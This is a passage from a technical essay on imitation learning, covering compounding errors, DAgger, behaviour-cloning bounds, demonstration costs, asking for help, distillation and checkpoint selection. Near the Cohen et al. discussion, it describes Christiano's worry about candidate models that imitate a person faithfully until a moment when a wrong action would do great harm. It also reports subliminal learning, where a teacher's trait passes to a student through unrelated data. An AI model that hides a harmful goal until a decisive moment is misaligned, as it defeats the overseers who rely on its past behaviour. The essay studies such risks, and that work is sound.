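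If a system that has only copied people has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it will get about 37 of 100 steps wrong on average. If each slip affected only one step, the average would be 1. The same measured error rate can therefore mean a nearly perfect system or a useless one, depending on what happens after a slip.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an intermediate case from earlier work by Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts a sequence using its own last output as the next input. The formula for the expected number of mistakes corresponds to a system in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip corrects it. At a slip rate of 1%, an average of about 29 outputs in a sequence of 100 are wrong.

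### Reliability per step, and recovery

When a task needs every step to go right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing it is the reliability of each step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Over 100 steps, a system that gets each step right with probability 0.99 usually fails, while one with probability 0.999 usually succeeds. A test that checks single actions would need several hundred of them to tell these two systems apart with any confidence. A task ten times as long requires an error rate per step about ten times lower for the same chance of success.

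Recovery changes this calculation, because a slip no longer has to end the run. Suppose a robot slips at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine slips in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Teaching the robot to re-grip a dropped sleeve helps as much here as making its grip ten times more accurate, and may be much easier. A language model that checks its working and corrects a wrong line benefits in the same way. But some slips can't be repaired, such as braking a car too late to stop in time.

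The calculation also fails when slips cluster. A robot might slip on only one garment in fifty but get half the steps wrong on that one. Its average reliability per step is then 99%, and it finishes 98% of its runs. Multiplying 99% across 100 steps would have predicted 37%.

### Asking the demonstrator about the copy's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples of recovery from the situations that the copy actually gets into. It works as follows:

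1. A person performs the task while a computer stores the situations and actions.
2. Engineers train a policy on the stored pairs.
3. The policy attempts the task, and the computer stores the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
4. The person supplies the action that they would have taken in each of those situations.
5. Engineers add the new pairs to the old ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.

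The engineers repeat the last three steps for several rounds and keep the policy that does best on a validation test. In early rounds, the person can take control at randomly chosen moments, and does so less often each round. This helps because a poor early policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

Each round tests the current policy in situations the policy itself produced. Training on all the rounds so far keeps the average error across rounds close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, a property called "no-regret". If that average is low, at least one of the policies must have made few errors in the situations it produced, which a low error rate on the demonstrator's runs does not guarantee.

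With enough rounds and enough runs in each, Ross and colleagues proved that one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. To see why it appears, imagine that the demonstrator takes over for the last step of a run, then for the last two, and so on until the demonstrator controls the whole run. Each change replaces one action by the copy, and saves at most $u$ when that action was wrong.

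If the demonstrator can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost therefore grows only in proportion to $T$. For example, if a driver can always get back to the middle of the road at a total cost of 2, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds about 2 to the cost, plus the constant term. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. The guarantee also requires that some policy of the chosen type match the demonstrator's actions across all the situations that the rounds produced, since otherwise $\epsilon_N$ stays high.

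Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to copy it from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added a lap of about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes policies from successive rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

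In Super Mario Bros., plain cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the copy had no example of getting over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in early rounds, but they learned to escape after the demonstrator supplied the right actions. They travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

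The gain was smaller in a test on handwriting, where the system read a word letter by letter and used its last guess as a clue to the next letter. It got 82% of letters right without that clue, 83.6% with the clue and ordinary training, and 85.5% with the clue and DAgger. A wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input, so errors had less chance to compound.

DAgger requires a person to give the correct action for situations the machine reached, in every round of training, although later methods need this help less often. The half-trained policy also has to perform the task during training, which is harmless in a kart game but dangerous on a road.

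### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was a standard reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. The bound comes from taking an average error rate per step and assuming the worst about where the errors fall. They instead start from $n$ complete demonstrations and work out how often a copy will differ from the demonstrator at any point in a run.

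The analysis applies to the usual log-probability objective of behaviour cloning. Until the first disagreement the two runs are identical, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whether the copy or the demonstrator is in control. A copy that rarely departs from the demonstrator's recorded runs will therefore also rarely go wrong on its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the copy's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

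$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. The length of the task enters only through $R$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. If the only reward is 1 for a neat fold at the end, the bound does not grow at all.

For example, with a million candidate policies and 1,380 demonstrations, $\ln|\Pi|/n$ is 0.01. For a task of 100 steps with a reward at each step, ignoring constant factors, the older analysis gives a shortfall of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which is total failure, while the new one gives 100 × 0.01 = 1.

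The result depends on several conditions:

- **The candidates include the demonstrator's policy.** Otherwise some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and in the worst case its cost can again grow with $T^2$.
- **One policy serves all the steps.** If each step has its own separate rule, there is more to learn in a longer task, and the shortfall can grow with $T^2$ when each step earns a reward. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical imitation learning shares its parameters across steps.
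- **The demonstrator is consistent.** If the demonstrator's actions vary at random, keeping the total shortfall below a fixed amount can take a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$, unless no single action changes the total reward much.

The result applies only partly to language models. They choose from a finite set of tokens and use the same parameters throughout a text, but human writers are not consistent in this sense, and nobody knows whether any network could match them exactly.

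Super Tux Kart probably failed the first condition. A person's steering is unlikely to be a linear function of 475 coarse pixels, and plain cloning did not improve with more data. Foster and colleagues made sure the condition held in their own experiments by using neural networks as demonstrators and giving the copies the same architecture. The gap between copy and demonstrator did not grow noticeably with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex demonstrator. These tests support the theory when its assumptions hold, but a robot learning from a person may not have the right architecture.

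Foster and colleagues also proved that when those conditions hold, no method of asking the demonstrator during training can improve on cloning in every case, though it can help a great deal in some cases. One of their constructions has two steps. The first is so complicated that cloning needs a huge number of demonstrations to reproduce it, but a simple correction at the second step fixes any mistake made in the first. DAgger needs only a few runs, because it can get the first step wrong and learn the correction. Similarly, an operator might pick up shirts in an elaborate way that is hard to copy, while straightening a badly held shirt is easy.

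### When actions are continuous

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can match a demonstrator exactly, but a steering angle or motor force can take any value in a range, so a copy will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrated this with functions whose slope cannot exceed a fixed limit. From $n$ error-free examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value on average, but in the worst case it never matches the value exactly. It is then certain to disagree with the demonstrator at some point during a run, so the argument for finite actions no longer gives a useful bound.

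Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the effects of a tiny miss can grow exponentially, even when the system damps disturbances both by itself and under the demonstrator's control. The proof centers on two machines that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, and the demonstrations used to learn its control contain no sideways error, but the learner must still choose some response $a$ to such an error. With one setting of the constants, a single step multiplies a sideways error by $1.5 + a$ in machine A and by $-0.875 + a$ in machine B.

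Setting $a$ to −1.5 removes the error in one step in machine A, but multiplies it by −2.375 at each step in machine B. The best compromise, about −0.31, makes the error grow by 19% per step in both, so a one-millimetre error becomes about 31 millimetres after 20 steps. Both machines would settle down if left alone. Machine A settles only because its two coordinates influence each other, and copying the demonstrator's response in the other coordinate cancels that influence. A learner with information about which machine it was controlling could choose a safe response.

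In the full theorem, the harm from the copy's errors over $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable prediction error, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the recorded runs, even if the recordings include rewards. It applies to policies that are smooth, choose their action from the current situation alone, and add either no randomness or the same randomness in every situation. If the system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on end, the factor can be as large as $2^T$, and no type of policy avoids it in general.

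The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The favourable result requires a copy that matches the demonstrator's every action in most runs, which is feasible when there are finitely many possible actions and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. The exponential result assumes that the learner can only approximate the demonstrator's actions, does not know how the system responds to errors, and sees demonstrations that leave out the errors that matter. It also describes the worst case. The simulated walker had continuous actions, but its copies showed no exponential growth in error.

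There are several ways to avoid the exponential growth when the system is stable:

- **Action chunking.** The policy plans a short series of actions and carries them out without looking again. A stable system has time to damp an error before the policy can react to it wrongly.
- **Diffusion policies.** These start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action. The randomness can differ from one situation to another, and in some systems it can cancel part of an error before it grows.
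- **More varied demonstrations.** If they spread widely enough around the usual path, and the demonstrator's control pulls the system back, even a plain smooth clone avoids exponential growth. Small random disturbances during recording can provide this variety, as ALVINN's shifted images did for the van.

Robotics researchers had mostly attributed the success of diffusion policies to their ability to represent several ways of doing a task. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies can help even when the demonstrator uses only one. On a simulated system built like the one in the proof, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Ordinary cloning got worse in use as training continued, although its prediction error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the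 system was stable and random errors did not build up. That result is peculiar to a system designed to be hard to copy, but it shows that engineers need to run a policy to find out whether it works.

### Faults that more copying does not cure

All of these bounds compare the copy with the demonstrator, who may be bad at the task. If an operator leaves a sleeve hanging out of one shirt in ten, a perfect copy does the same. Engineers can discard demonstrations that ended badly, but that won't show them that a method which usually works is worse than another. DAgger does not help much either, because the same person supplies the corrections.

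Random mistakes are easier to remove than habitual ones. Suppose an operator chooses the right action 95% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise. A clone that reproduces these frequencies completes 20 steps without error only 36% of the time. If it always takes its most probable action instead, it makes no errors. But this rule also removes good actions that the demonstrator seldom used, because frequency alone does not distinguish them from mistakes. The robot whose operator gripped the cuff on 80% of shirts and the better seam on 20% would grip the cuff every time, and its success rate would fall from 66% to 60%.

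A demonstrator may also act on knowledge that the learner lacks. For example, an operator standing beside the robot may see a sleeve that is hidden from its camera. The operator reaches left or right depending on where the sleeve is, but the camera image looks the same either way. If the two sides are equally common, a clone that has only the image learns to choose each side half the time. Even after a million demonstrations, it will be wrong on half of the shirts. The robot ought to lift the shirt and look underneath, but the operator never demonstrated this because they never needed to do it.

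The Mario demonstrator had this kind of advantage, because it had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each action would lead to. The learner had only features of the recent images, its last actions and Mario's condition. This may be one reason even the DAgger policies did not complete every stage. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the learner was also a simple linear model, which might have failed some stages even with the demonstrator's information.

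A system that copies can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it, which researchers call causal confusion. For example, suppose a self-driving car makes ten decisions per second and receives its own previous action as an input. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light provides about 300 examples, and in all but one of them the driver repeats the previous action. A policy that always repeats its last action matches the driver's action 99.7% of the time, but it will keep the car stopped when the light turns green.

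Recording more drivers does not help, because their waits follow the same pattern. Leaving out the previous action may not be enough either, since the car's speed provides much the same information. Corrections help because they break the pattern. If the copied policy keeps the car stopped at a green light for 30 seconds, a person who labels those situations will supply 300 examples in which repeating the last action is wrong.

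## How much human effort does the first stage take, and how can it be cut?

Most remedies for a copied policy's mistakes require more human work, whether more demonstrations, more varied ones, or corrections in every round of training. Human time is also the hardest input to scale up. A computer can reuse a recording thousands of times at little cost, but someone first has to perform the task at human speed, and ten operators cost ten times as much as one.

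Robot demonstrations are especially slow to collect because they usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) estimates that teleoperation takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, or 38 episodes of picking something up and putting it elsewhere. One person filming their own hands yields about 45 minutes, or 214 episodes, per person-hour. At the teleoperation rate, 300 shirt folds would take about eight person-hours, and probably more, since folding a shirt takes longer than moving an object. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per teleoperated demonstration, including resetting the scene, or two hours for 150.

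Those figures leave out equipment and training. *HumanScale* (2026) puts even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000. *SiMDex* (2026) kept about 12.4 hours of recordings for three industrial assembly tasks, roughly half of what it collected. Much of the rest came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning to use the robot and made more mistakes. An opinion piece in The Robot Report claims that humanoid-robot companies are spending most of the billions of dollars they raised in 18 months on people to operate robots, but its author argues against the whole approach.

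Recording a person doing the task directly is faster than teleoperation, with estimates ranging from about twice as fast, in *EgoHumanoid* (2026), to about five times as fast, in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The difference depends partly on the task. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times as long for jobs such as clearing a table or folding clothes, which need both hands and careful control of force.

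Video contains no motor commands for a robot, so software has to convert the person's hand movements into robot movements. This can work well. *EgoLoAF* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on first-person video and reports an average score of 73.1 across four tasks, compared with 74.4 for the same number of frames of teleoperation. *Real2Sem2Real* generated 2,000 episodes from a single video, which took about a minute of human time and two and a half hours altogether. All of these episodes come from one performance by one person, so they probably vary more in the objects used than in how the task is done.

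For language models, the expensive demonstrations are the ones that specialists write. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations, experienced professionals wrote the assignments and a sample answer to each. Each answer took about seven hours and cost about $360 at typical wages. OpenAI uses the collection to test models, not to train them, but a thousand training examples of the same kind would take 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade training data, said in October 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average. At that rate, the thousand examples would cost about $600,000.

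### Why the cost matters for safety

Developers can choose not to use safety methods that make their AI less efficient. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, compared a "benchmark" AI, built in whatever way works, with an aligned version built from the same ingredients. The aligned version should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and remain so as the ingredients improve. If nobody can build such a version, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI will grow in influence. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the aim as building assistants that only try to help their operators and can compete with unaligned alternatives. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, likewise warned of large gaps between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

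Christiano saw some value in a safe method even if it was costly. Society would then face a legal and political problem, which would be easier to solve the closer the aligned version came to matching the unaligned one. It is easier to legally require a precaution that adds 5% to costs than one that doubles them.

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing would hardly notice $600,000 for expert answers. Cost is a stronger objection when human effort grows with everything the system does. In Kumar's 2016 profile, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano observed that a person could spend several hours analysing a decision that a machine made in one second. At that ratio, people can't check every decision, however cheap the original demonstrations were. Developers do ordinary copying anyway because it works, so the objection applies mainly to the extra effort that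 makes copying reliable.

In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk from about 2017, Owain Evans set three requirements for a system that learns to serve someone's values. It should converge on the right policy given unlimited data, need little data to get close, and be safe while it is still learning. RL theorists usually require only the first two. Evans argued that starting from imitation makes learning safe only if the imitation is perfect, so he added a person who watches the learner and blocks any action that would be unacceptable even during training.

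In experiments with Atari games, a person blocked catastrophic actions for about four hours, and then a network trained on the person's decisions took over. In Pong, where the researchers declared part of the screen off limits, the network blocked every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames. In Road Runner, it reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

Evans broke down the human time for Pong as

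$$120 \text{ catastrophes} \times 166 \text{ frames per catastrophe} \times 0.8 \text{ seconds per frame} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The learner attempted catastrophes often because it began knowing nothing. If it had already learned to avoid them, so that only one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A person has to watch a safer system for longer to find its remaining faults, so saving human time means choosing what people look at.

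### Choosing better examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued for small sets of well-chosen examples. The team fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. They wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took most of the others from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. In tests with a smaller model, increasing the number of examples from one source up to sixteenfold did not clearly improve the results. The team concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

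Two projects extended the idea to mathematical reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on 817 worked solutions brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 questions from about 59,000. The team removed badly formatted items and questions that smaller models could already answer, then sampled from many subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning.

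| Training examples in *s1* | AIME 2024 problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

Training on carefully chosen examples gave most of the benefit of the full set with about a sixtieth of the computation. However, the results for chosen and random examples differed by only four problems, which is too few to read much into the size of the gap.

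Both projects relied on more human effort than a thousand examples would take. Each started with a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. An older Qwen model of the same size, trained on the LIMO examples, solved only about one AIME problem in ten. Stronger models wrote reasoning for the examples: Google's Gemini for *s1*, and DeepSeek-R1 and others for LIMO. Both projects also selected their problems from large pools that people had already written. A few examples can make a model use abilities it already has, but a robot policy without comparable pretraining would probably need many more.

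### What a smaller set can miss

A test on common cases may not reveal what is lost by using a smaller set of demonstrations. Suppose 90% of a household's laundry is ordinary shirts, and the rest is ten unusual kinds of garment, such as hooded tops and children's rompers, at 1% each. Suppose also that a robot folds a kind of garment correctly 98% of the time if its demonstrations included that kind, and never otherwise.

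With 300 demonstrations of randomly chosen laundry, the chance of missing a given unusual garment is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, and the robot's overall failure rate is about 2.5%. With 30 demonstrations, the chance of missing it is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, and the failure rate rises to 9.3%. Cutting the demonstrations by 90% almost quadruples the failure rate, but a test on ordinary shirts would show no change.

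If the robot starts with the 30 demonstrations and requests another whenever it meets an unfamiliar kind of garment, it eventually needs about 37, because the first 30 miss 7.4 kinds on average. Its failure rate falls to 2%, slightly lower than with 300 demonstrations, for an eighth of the operator's work.

This works only if the robot recognises that a garment is unfamiliar, can wait for an answer, and has a person available who knows what to do. A robot that mistakes a hood for a collar will fold it wrongly without asking, and a car in a skid can't wait for an answer. False alarms also take up human time. If the robot asked about one familiar garment in ten, it would interrupt the operator nearly thirty times in the next 300 garments.

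### Asking only when unsure

Recognising an unfamiliar case is hard. Taylor and colleagues retold an old parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its pictures had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect the weather. One hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness both fitted every training picture. They give different answers for a Soviet tank under clouds, so labelling one such picture would show which is right. A system that keeps only one hypothesis cannot detect this difference, and Taylor and colleagues noted that neural networks are often overconfident.

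Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned disagreement into a rule for asking. Their imitator learns while it works, in a world that never resets. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, and then works as follows:

1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of candidates that gave that action a high probability and lowers the weight of the others.
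2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These numbers usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

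Suppose two candidates remain. On an ordinary shirt, one gives the cuff grip a probability of 0.8 and the seam grip 0.2, while the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator uses each grip with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.7 for the cuff and 0.2 for the seam, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. On a hooded top, one candidate gives the cuff grip 0.9 and the seam grip 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The lower probability is 0.1 for each grip, so the imitator asks 80% of the time.

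If the true model of the demonstrator is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability they give an action cannot exceed the true one. The imitator is therefore never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action by itself, and never takes one that the demonstrator would never take. If the true model started with weight $w$, the chance that it is always kept is at least $1-\alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer because it raises this bound, but it also keeps more candidates, so the imitator asks more questions.

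Cohen and colleagues also proved that the questions become rarer. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^3\right] \leq s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

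The theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that the imitator causes a dangerous event over $t$ steps, based on the chance that the demonstrator would have caused it. This bound approaches zero as the demonstrator's chance does. The result applies to runs in which the true model stays among the kept candidates, and it doesn't assume a maximum for how bad an event can be.

The guarantees are much weaker numerically than their wording suggests. With two actions, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $s$ is 960,000, and an imitator could ask for help at 10% of steps for 960 million steps without breaking the first bound. Rearranging the proof of the theorem on dangerous events shows that its limit falls below 100% only when the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below $e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}$. With the same values and only ten steps, this threshold is about one in $10^{199}$. The theorem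 is therefore informative only about events the demonstrator would essentially never cause, which excludes ordinary one-in-a-million accidents.

In a simulation, the method did far better than these worst cases. The imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or on about 4% of requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The task was easy for the method because the true model was among the candidates and their weights could be calculated separately for each preference.

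Neither holds for real people. Cohen and colleagues accepted that any computational model of a demonstrator will differ somewhat from the actual demonstrator. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the method has to keep weights for a vast number of candidates, while ordinary training produces one network. Cohen announced the method in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and the comments include a long exchange about how much computation it needs.

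Christiano worried about candidate models that predict the person correctly until a moment when a wrong action would do great harm. In a variant proposed by another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, each prediction takes more resources as the prior weight of these harmful models grows relative to that of the right model. Christiano saw a significant chance that this ratio is $2^{100}$ or more. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, the harmful models would only have to be 100 bits shorter than the right one to reach that ratio, which would not have surprised him for models a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the right model to be shorter, since a harmful one has to predict the person and also determine when to stop doing so. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. The dispute remains open because nobody has measured the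 ratio.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) avoided this kind of list in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by having the learner ask a mentor when a situation is too unlike those it has already met. The learner assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations. They proved that its total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even when some mistakes are permanent.

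The bound on the shortfall weakens as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, $n$, increases, because over $T$ steps it grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the bound on the average shortfall per step to about 3% of its initial level when $n$ is 1, but only to 53% when $n$ is 10. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so a practical system needs a compact description in which similar situations require similar actions.

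Engineers can approximate the idea by training several networks on the same demonstrations and having the system ask a person for help when their outputs differ. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this made an imitator more robust. This method takes much less computation than using a full list of candidates, but networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake, and the system would then not ask for help.

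### Using a stronger model as the demonstrator

Developers can also replace the person with a model that already does the task well. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared mostly with its own models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a base model of the same size trained directly with RL scored 47.0%.

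Copying a teacher's finished answers is still behaviour cloning, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. On-policy distillation corrects this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

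where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher 0.1%, that token adds ln 500, or about 6.2. The method resembles DAgger with a machine supplying the corrections, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one pass or fail per answer.

Thinking Machines described the method in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) and cited results from Alibaba's Qwen team. Starting from the same model, RL reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but a developer that already has a teacher can use it for many students.

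The teacher still depends on human effort, because it learned from text that people wrote. But the student now learns people's norms second-hand, along with the teacher's mistakes and any habits the teacher picked up while practising for reward. The student learns a norm such as not sweeping a cup off the table only if the teacher learned it and kept it.

Filtering the teacher's answers may not remove such habits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a student model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by using a different base model for the student, though they often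 distil a large model into a smaller one from the same family.

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to copy. The developer can use older or specialised models for parts of the work, but for tasks that no existing system does well, the examples have to come from people or from the model's own practice.

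## Is a consistent or a varied starting point better for later practice?

After collecting demonstrations, developers have to decide how long to train a policy on them. Longer training usually makes the policy succeed more often on a single attempt, but it can also narrow the range of behaviours the policy tries. Consistency helps a robot that will be deployed without further training, but a robot that will practise also needs variety, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur.

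Suppose two policies face the same ten tasks. Policy A solves six of them every time and never solves the other four. Policy B solves each task on 30% of attempts.

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@8 | Groups of eight attempts that mix successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 94% | 94% |

Retrying doesn't help A, because its result on a task never changes. B overtakes A from the third attempt onwards, with a 66% chance of having solved a task by then, against 60% for A. B fails all eight attempts at a task with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%. A is the better choice for a user who gets only one attempt. But an RL method that compares the attempts in a group would learn nothing from A, since all eight attempts at any task get the same reward. With B, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, so practice could raise its success on all ten tasks,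 including the four that A never solves.

### Why longer copying narrows a policy

Behaviour cloning may lose variety as training continues, although in theory it should preserve it, as it did for the operator who gripped the cuff on 80% of shirts and the seam on 20%. That calculation assumes that the same situation recurs, but no two camera images of a shirt are identical. Early in training, a network responds similarly to similar images, so it reproduces the 80:20 mix. With more training, it can learn to tell the recorded images apart and match each one to the grip the operator used. On a new shirt, it may then always use the grip from the most similar recording.

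Sun, Simchowitz and Song's *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found signs of this in diffusion policies for robots. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their actions on the same unseen images. The actions first became more alike, then became less alike as each policy's actions moved closer to the recordings it had trained on.

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including threading and assembling three pieces. Each had 200 demonstrations from MimicGen, a system that generates robot demonstrations from human ones. Training lasted 800 epochs, or passes through the data, and Sun and colleagues saved checkpoints (copies of the policy) along the way. They ran each checkpoint repeatedly from 500 starting positions and averaged pass@k over the positions. They measured reliability by pass@1 and coverage by pass@k at large $k$.

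Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger $k$. In one run on the assembly task, pass@1 rose from 29.9% to 32.8% between epochs 400 and 800, while pass@10 fell from 63.9% to 59.1%. Late in training on the threading task, more starting positions produced no success in 32 runs, but more also produced many successes.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@10 falls. Suppose an early checkpoint succeeds on 60% of runs from an easy position and 10% from a hard one, and a later checkpoint succeeds on 80% and 1%. The average pass@1 rises from 35% to 40.5%, but the average pass@10 falls from 83% to 55%. Ten attempts from the easy position were already almost certain to include a success, so the change in pass@10 comes from the hard position.

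The pattern appeared in networks with 24 million to a billion parameters, under several learning-rate schedules, and in a large pretrained robot model trained on 65 simulated tasks. Using 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally reduced the loss of coverage, as one would expect if memorising a limited set of recordings causes it.

Sun and colleagues also traced most of the loss to the last two of the ten steps their diffusion policy takes to produce an action. When they used the network from epoch 200 for those two steps and the network from epoch 800 for the rest, they recovered most of the early checkpoint's advantage in pass@10, but pass@1 fell.

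### Choosing a checkpoint without running the robot

Engineers often choose a checkpoint by its validation loss, the average error on demonstrations kept out of training, or use the last one. This average can improve even as the policy stops producing its best actions. Suppose half of an early policy's actions match the demonstrator's exactly and half miss by 10 units, while a later policy always misses by 4. The average miss falls from 5 to 4, but the later policy never produces the right action. In the robot experiments, the average action error was also generally lower at late checkpoints, even after pass@k at large $k$ had begun to fall.

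Looking only at the best of many sampled actions leads to the opposite mistake. If one action in ten is excellent, the best of 64 samples will almost certainly be excellent, but the chance of taking 20 excellent actions in a row is $0.1^{20}$. Sun and colleagues found that selecting checkpoints by this measure gave ones that were too early.

Measuring pass@k directly is impractical on a real robot. The threading experiment took 32 runs from each of 500 positions, or 16,000 runs per checkpoint. Sun and colleagues instead used the whole spread of errors on held-out demonstrations:

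1. For each held-out image, draw many actions from the checkpoint and measure how far each one is from the demonstrator's.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest, and average the errors at each rank over all the images.
3. Take logarithms, then rescale the errors at each rank so that the best checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1.
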